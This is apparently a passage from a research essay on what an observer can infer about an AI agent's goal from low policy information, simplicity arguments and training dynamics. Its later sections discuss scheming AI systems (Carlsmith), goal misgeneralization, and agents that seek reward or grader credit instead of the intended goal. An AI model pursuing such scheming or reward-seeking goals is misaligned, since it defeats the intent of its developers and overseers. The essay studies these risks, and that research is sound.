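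If just 1% of the long tables the observer considers possible have a dominant action, the probability of a constant policy under "some long table" rises from 1 in 262,144 to about 1 in 100, and the ratio falls to about 100 to 1. Short objectives need the same correction, because some of them, such as "repeat the symbol", never lead to a constant policy. If only one short objective in ten has a dominant action, the ratio falls further, to about 10 to 1.

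The collapsed language model shows that this problem arises in practice. Its reward depended directly on its reply, and it nearly always gave the same one. An observer comparing the hypothesis that one reply is best everywhere with the hypothesis that rewards were assigned to replies at random would have overwhelmingly favored the first, which was close to the truth about which replies earned reward. But concluding from this that the objective was short would have been wrong, as far as anyone knows, because the reward came from a very large grader.

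### Which setting fits real observers

Few observers know as little as the theorem assumes. An analyst who intercepts numbered commands to an unfamiliar machine and codes for its state might come close. If the command never changed, the analyst could not tell whether the operator's goal was simple.

Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices face a milder version of the same problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the number of unknowns in a decision problem with the number of values a policy supplies when it includes the probability of each choice, not just the best action. By their formula, a problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 431 unknowns, and the policy supplies only 30 values, so researchers have to get the rest from elsewhere. One study they cite inferred what professional tennis players believe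 about their serves by assuming a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. A study of Google Maps, by contrast, could rely on a map of the roads, and used 110 million trips to estimate which routes travelers prefer, producing a reward function with 360 million parameters.

Knowing the dynamics changes the result for rewards over states. Suppose the observer knows that the ten states are cells in a corridor, and that two of the four buttons move the agent left and right while the other two leave it where it is. The agent is patient, so it heads straight for the cell with the highest reward. If it goes right from each of the first nine cells, the last cell must be the best. An agent with the objective "reach cell 10" would always do this, whereas one with the objective "reach cell 5" would go left from cells 6 to 9.

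The observer now knows which cell is best, but still knows nothing about the length of the objective. A list of ten random rewards has its highest value in the last cell one time in ten. An objective that rewards a single cell, chosen uniformly from the ten, also rewards the last cell one time in ten. The likelihood ratio between the two kinds of objective is therefore 1, as it was when the observer didn't know the dynamics.

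Rewards for the action itself are common wherever someone scores each act separately, as with a language model graded on every reply or a contestant in a quiz. Many real rewards combine both kinds. For example, a delivery driver cares about arriving and also dislikes certain roads.

An experimenter who can change the dynamics can often tell the two kinds of reward apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that one can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it act with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. The agents in their proof randomize, choosing better actions more often, so their policies carry more information about the reward than a strictly optimal policy.

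The swap from Harwood and colleagues' proof can serve as a cruder test for a strictly optimal agent with a constant policy. The tester exchanges what the third key and another key do in one state only, and lets the agent learn about the change. If the agent's reward depends only on states and the third key was the only optimal choice in that state, the agent must now press the other key there, so its policy is no longer constant. An agent rewarded for pressing the third key keeps pressing it.

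## What can be inferred about an agent's goal from low policy information

If an agent does nearly the same thing everywhere, an observer might conclude that some short objective would explain its behavior. The claim that the agent's own objective is short is much stronger. For the collapsed language model, "write this phrase" would explain almost every reply, but training rewarded whatever a 144 GB grader approved.

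If a policy has a short description, it is optimal for some short objective, because one can reward exactly the acts the policy takes. Describing that objective takes only a few more lines than describing the policy.

### Low policy information does not guarantee a short explanation

Low I(S;A) doesn't guarantee that the policy has a short description. Suppose an agent responds to everything by reciting the same million random digits. If the whole recitation counts as one action, the policy information is 0 bits. But any program for this policy almost certainly has to encode the digits, which takes about 3.3 million bits.

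The same is true of any objective for which the recital is the only optimal behavior, unless the digits are somewhere in the environment. If a short objective and a simple environment were enough, a short program could print the digits by searching for the optimal behavior. But if the digits are the combination of a safe, the objective can be just "open the safe", because the lock determines the digits.

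If an agent has few actions and never randomizes, zero policy information guarantees that its policy has a short description. For example, if it has eight keys and always presses the same one, 3 bits are enough to specify which.

This guarantee disappears if the policy information is merely low. Policy information is an average over states, so rare exceptions hardly affect it, however complicated they are. Suppose an agent with two buttons faces a billion equally likely states. It presses the second button in a million of them, scattered at random, and the first button in the rest. Its policy information is 0.011 bits, and an observer would see it press the first button 999 times in 1,000, yet a list of the exceptions takes about 11 million bits.

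### Is "always choose A" a goal?

Campolo treated a goal as a short description of what an agent does across many environments. Shah objected that "always choose action A" is also a short description but is not goal-directed.

Campolo agreed, mainly because such an agent does nothing to ensure that it can still choose A if something goes wrong. Campolo said one could call A its goal, but the agent would be bad at pursuing it, and the missing quality might be robustness. Another participant suggested that the problem is locality, since this goal concerns only the agent's own output and we usually think of goals as being about the world. Campolo found the distinction useful but did not think every goal has to be about the world.

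An observer can test whether an agent pursues a goal robustly by watching how it responds to obstacles. Suppose that in one of every ten states a cover blocks key A, and pressing key B removes it. An agent with the goal of pressing A will press B when the cover is closed, so its policy information is 0.47 bits. An agent that follows the rule "press A" will keep hitting the cover, and its policy information is 0 bits. Without obstacles, the two agents behave identically. Even this simple goal therefore requires some policy information when obstacles can arise, and a policy that stays constant when they do arise is evidence against a robustly pursued goal.

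Alternatively, the agent that keeps hitting the cover may have the goal of pressing A but be unable to detect the cover.

### Behavior does not separate goals from abilities

A novice tennis player wants to win points but plays the same stroke whatever the ball's spin. An observer who assumed the novice was playing optimally would conclude that the novice's goal was to play that stroke.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in general. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

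Without further assumptions, an agent's policy doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy and reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Comparing the agent's behavior across environments can help identify the reward function if the agent acts optimally, but not necessarily if the planner is unknown.

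One might hope to solve this by choosing the simplest explanation. But Mindermann and Armstrong showed that some absurd explanations are always close to the shortest. For an agent that always presses the third key, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and press the third key | 0 for every key | It has no preferences |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the third key, 0 for the others | It does what it most wants |
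| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the third key, 0 for the others | It does what it least wants |

Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function and is only slightly longer than the policy. None can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy.

The last two rows are an example of a general trick. Any explanation can be changed by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse the signs again before it starts. The two changes cancel, so the behavior stays the same and the explanation is only a few symbols longer. For example, a person who seems to love chocolate could equally hate it and systematically eat it by mistake.

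These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. A contrived language could express the true explanation as a single symbol.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any explanation we would find reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, experimenters found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds. Philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive people's values from their behavior.

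### Might Occam's razor be enough after all?

In an online reply, a critic pointed out that an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. The absurd explanations all contain the policy, and perhaps the shortest way to write down a person's policy is to write down their real goals and planner, then apply the planner to the goals. If so, a search through all explanations in order of length would find the true one first and the absurd ones slightly later, because they are built from it.

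The critic also thought the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and one can construct absurd combinations of these in the same way. Yet most people still think simplicity helps physicists find the right laws.

Armstrong replied that inferring people's goals differs from physics. Physicists try to predict what happens, including in situations that never arise, but we could predict a person's every action perfectly and still not know which ones were mistakes. A reasonable explanation has to identify the mistakes as well as give the policy, so it must be longer than the policy unless there is a simple way to derive people's mistakes from their behavior. The critic answered that this begs the question, because if the real goals and planner are the shortest way to produce the policy, identifying the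 mistakes adds no length. Armstrong accepted that a simple derivation might exist but took the failure to find one as evidence against it.

Small differences in the length of an explanation can matter when we infer an agent's goal from its behavior. If we halve an explanation's probability for every additional bit, one that is 10 bits longer is about 1,000 times less probable. But the true explanation is not necessarily the shorter one. In code, "maximize a == 3" and "minimize a != 3" have the same length, and both describe an agent that always presses key 3. The second agent's reward is a != 3, so it would get more reward from any other key. Simplicity alone may therefore be insufficient to identify the goal.

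The critic's hypothesis is much less plausible for a constant policy than for a varied one. "Win at chess" plus a search procedure is far shorter than a list of moves for every position, so the goal helps to compress the behavior. "Always press the third key" is already about as short as a description can get, and adding a real goal and planner only makes it longer. For the same reason, "always plays this stroke" is a shorter account of the novice's tennis than "wants to win points but can't read the spin", even though the longer account is the correct one.

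An observer could do better by looking at the novice's other behavior. Someone who books lessons, studies opponents and argues about line calls probably wants to win, and that one goal explains these activities more briefly than a list would. But this evidence comes from the part of the novice's behavior that varies. Mindermann and Armstrong recommend adding assumptions about which goals and mistakes are plausible, and they think people already share such assumptions when they judge each other.

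### When information has a price

An agent can also have low policy information because using information is costly. Suppose it maximizes

average reward − βI(S;A),

where β is the price of information. Here we measure I(S;A) in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Take the symbol task, still with a reward of 1 for each match, but with only two equally likely symbols and two keys. If the agent matches with probability q, it maximizes

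q − β[ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln[q/(1 − q)] = 1/β, and so

q = 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)).

An agent whose goal is to match the symbol presses the matching key 73% of the time at β = 1, and its policy information is 0.16 bits. With the same goal at β = 0.25, it presses the matching key 98% of the time, and its policy information is 0.87 bits.

The next table adds two variants of the task. In one, the same symbol appears nine times in ten. The other has eight equally likely symbols and eight keys.

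| Price β, per nat | Two equally likely symbols | Two symbols, one shown 90% of the time | Eight equally likely symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 3 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.87 bits | 0.34 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |

At β = 1, the agent with eight symbols uses less information than the agent with two, even though perfect performance would take three times as much. At this β, the agent does best by making the matching key only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as each other key. With seven other keys, this raises the chance of a match from 12.5% to just 28%.

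When one symbol is much more common, the policy can become exactly constant. For any β above about 0.46, the agent always presses the key for the common symbol and is wrong one time in ten. An observer could not distinguish it from an agent rewarded for pressing that key.

The agent's behavior depends only on the ratio of its reward to the penalty β on policy information. An agent that receives 4 for each match with β = 1 behaves exactly like one that receives 1 with β = 0.25. Low policy information can therefore mean that the penalty is high or that little reward is at stake. If we count the penalty as part of the goal, agents with different penalties have different goals, but these differ only by one number, and their descriptions are about equally long.

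In a September 2026 study, Wu and Sims trained agents on this kind of objective. The agents had to reach a goal on a frozen lake without falling into a hole, or walk past a cliff without falling off. For each task, the researchers kept the reward the same, varied β from 0 to 5, and averaged the results over 50 training runs. Agents that used less information earned less reward.

As β rose, the agents increasingly acted out of habit in most of the grid, but they still departed from their habits near the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where mistakes lost them a lot of reward. An observer can therefore learn more from where an agent uses information than from how much it uses on average. If an agent responds closely to its position only near a hole, the hole probably matters to it.

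When Wu and Sims changed the layout every 100 episodes, agents with a higher β, and so a larger penalty on policy information, lost less reward immediately after each change but earned less in the end. An observer who sees little variation in behavior might be looking at a policy that suits many environments fairly well.

### Does a search procedure make a policy simpler?

Wu and Sims penalized policy information directly. Ordinary neural network training usually has no such penalty, but many researchers think it favors simplicity in some form. Even so, trained agents may not tend to have simple goals. That conclusion assumes that training favors simple policies and that simple policies come from simple goals, but "simple" can mean something different at each step.

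*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes simplicity bias as a tendency of networks toward simple functions, even before training. The same tendency could apply to policies, but a network can compute a simple function without having any goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) suggests that training that favors short programs may produce mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. If a good policy is complicated, a search procedure can be a much shorter way to specify it. For example, a list of every turn through a long maze takes a lot of space, while a general program for finding a path is short. Training on a single maze, if it strongly favored short programs, might therefore produce a system that could solve any maze.

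This argument applies only to policies that are complicated to write out. The 2019 paper notes that simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe and that a system gains nothing by learning to search. A policy of always pressing the same key leaves even less to compress. If the argument is right, a short constant policy gives us less reason to think that the system has an internal objective, let alone a simple one.

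The argument also depends on measuring simplicity by program length and ignoring running time. Search takes little code but runs slowly. According to the 2019 paper, a penalty on running time should discourage search, because training could then work out useful rules in advance. The post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* argues that a preference for simplicity might be enough to favor search only in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes.

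Even a short program may need a large network. A three-line Python loop can run a thousand times, but a basic network that passes its input through each layer once can't repeat a step, so it needs separate parameters for every repetition.

Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity in his analysis of whether training favors scheming AI systems. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to write a network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly how few of its parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He finds parameter simplicity more relevant to training, since an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other tasks.

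Carlsmith also warns against a third use of "simple", in which a hypothesis is called simple just because it was probable to begin with. One might expect a schemer because most of the goals that fit the training would lead to scheming, even if each of those goals is as complicated as the one the designers intended.

### How much does a simpler goal save?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that an unintended goal will often be simpler than the intended one. Many goals usually fit the training, but only a few also match the intended goal outside it, so some of the others are likely to have shorter descriptions. By analogy, humans care about food and pain, which are closely related to what they sense. To care directly about spreading their genes, early humans would have needed an innate model of DNA, because they could not have learned about it by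 observation.

Carlsmith estimates how many fewer parameters a model would need if its goal were simpler. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes about a million parameters at most. But a capable model needs a concept of honesty anyway to understand what people are talking about, so the only relevant parameters are the extra ones needed to turn a concept it already has into something it pursues.

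Specifying a typical goal could take very few more parameters than specifying the simplest one. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, then 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest possible goal over a typical one saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's total. Carlsmith offers this only as a rough guide, since nobody knows how networks turn concepts into goals.

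Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training selects for simplicity. It is negligible as a share of the model's parameters. But if every additional bit halved the probability that training would produce a goal, a goal 50 bits shorter would be about a million billion times more likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way, and he points out that very strong selection for simple goals has odd consequences. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up pursuing hydrogen, which had played no part in its training. He is skeptical of such predictions, and most accounts of how AI systems acquire goals also give reason to doubt them.

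One common reason for expecting a preference for simplicity also does not apply to goals. Simple theories are often true, so a learning method that prefers them tends to make better predictions. But Carlsmith notes that a system can't become more accurate by having a simpler goal unless there are objectively correct goals.

The following table compares what different pressures toward simplicity act on. None of the last three is a pressure on policy information itself.

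| Pressure | What it reduces | Would it favor a constant policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of information | I(S;A) | Yes, if the price is high enough |
| Preference for short programs | Length of the code for the network's algorithm | Only if the constant action is itself short to specify |
| Preference for few parameters | Parameters the network uses for its algorithm | Often, but a simple varied policy may also be cheap |
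| Preference for cheap goals | Extra parameters that turn a concept into a goal | Not in itself |

### Simple policies early in training

Recent experiments provide some evidence that training favors simple policies, at least at first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find cheese on a grid of 11 × 11 open cells. In the runs they examined most closely, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the other 60%.

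The reward for reaching the cheese never changed, but the agents' policy changed in distinct stages. They first learned to go up or left with equal probability, wherever they and the cheese were. This policy has an I(S;A) of exactly 0. Next they headed for the top left corner but passed through the cheese if it was on a shortest route there. Finally they went straight to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is low when many similar settings of the network's parameters perform about equally well, so that training doesn't have to set them precisely. Across 25 agents, the average was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The policy's complexity therefore increased more than elevenfold, while the objective stayed equally short.

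The researchers had predicted this order from a theory of an idealized learner. After n episodes, the learner weighs n times a policy's average shortfall in reward against ln n times its learning coefficient. Early on, it can prefer a simple policy that earns less. As n grows, the shortfall matters more, and at some point the learner switches to the more complex policy.

Given the difference of 300 between the first and third stages, the idealized learner would switch after about 31,000 episodes if the simple policy earned 0.1 less per episode, and after about 4.6 million if it earned only 0.001 less. A policy that ignores the state can therefore persist for a long time if it fails only in rare or unimportant situations. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, is arguably an example.

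An observer who watched one of the cheese agents during its first stage would have measured 0 bits and might have concluded that its goal was just to go up and left. By the end of training, the same agent, with the same reward, was following the cheese anywhere on the grid. The agent may have acquired a new goal during training, or it may have had no goal at first. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities, and the learning coefficient applies to the network's policy, whatever its goal.

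The policy doesn't determine the coefficient either. The coefficient fell gradually during the last stage, even though the agents' behavior hardly changed, because the network's implementation of the same policy became simpler. The observer could not have detected this from the agents' actions.

This evidence is limited because the environment is very small and it is unclear how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training. The order of the stages also depended on the settings. When future rewards counted for more, some agents skipped the middle stage and went directly from ignoring the cheese to following it.

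### What else shapes a learned goal

Brown and Young found that when the objects in two successive training stages shared a feature, such as their color, reversing the stages could greatly change which objects their maze agents preferred in the end. This suggests that training doesn't simply select the shortest goal that fits its rewards. If it did, the order of the stages shouldn't matter once an agent had mastered the last one.

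Agents seemed to value a new feature less when it appeared alongside one that had already been useful. Suppose an agent first learns to reach red crosses and then red rings. It comes to value red more strongly, but values rings less than it would if red hadn't already been useful. "Reach rings" and "reach red things" are about equally short, so description length doesn't explain the difference.

These preferences were at least partly systematic. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices that they had left out of the calculation. The predictions identified the more popular object in about 90% of pairs, although training had never required the agents to choose consistently between new objects.

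One could still say that training favors simple goals, if "simple" means that the network already has most of what it needs to pursue the goal. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that concepts prominent in training may be easier to turn into goals. But simplicity in this sense depends on the network's history, so an observer can't estimate it from the length of a sentence describing the goal.

The training method also affects which goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training rules out goal misgeneralization if it comes close to minimizing the largest expected regret instead of maximizing average reward. A simpler substitute goal may fit most levels equally well, but under this method that does not make up for failing badly in one level.

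Training on varied tasks may favor short goals that lead to highly varied behavior. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a system can either learn separate behaviors for different tasks or reason about how to get reward. As the tasks become more diverse, training becomes more likely to produce reward-seeking, even if it was very improbable at the start. "Get reward" is a short goal, but an agent that pursues it across thousands of tasks has to act differently in nearly all of them, so its policy information would be high.

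A preference for short goals would not identify a single goal either. Redwood Research points out that a system might seek reward over a whole training episode or only the credit that training assigns to an individual action. Both goals are short and can produce nearly the same behavior during training. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that such small differences in motivation can lead to very different outcomes once a system is in use. To distinguish motives that fit the same behavior, researchers have to create situations in which those motives conflict, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing what models believed about their graders.
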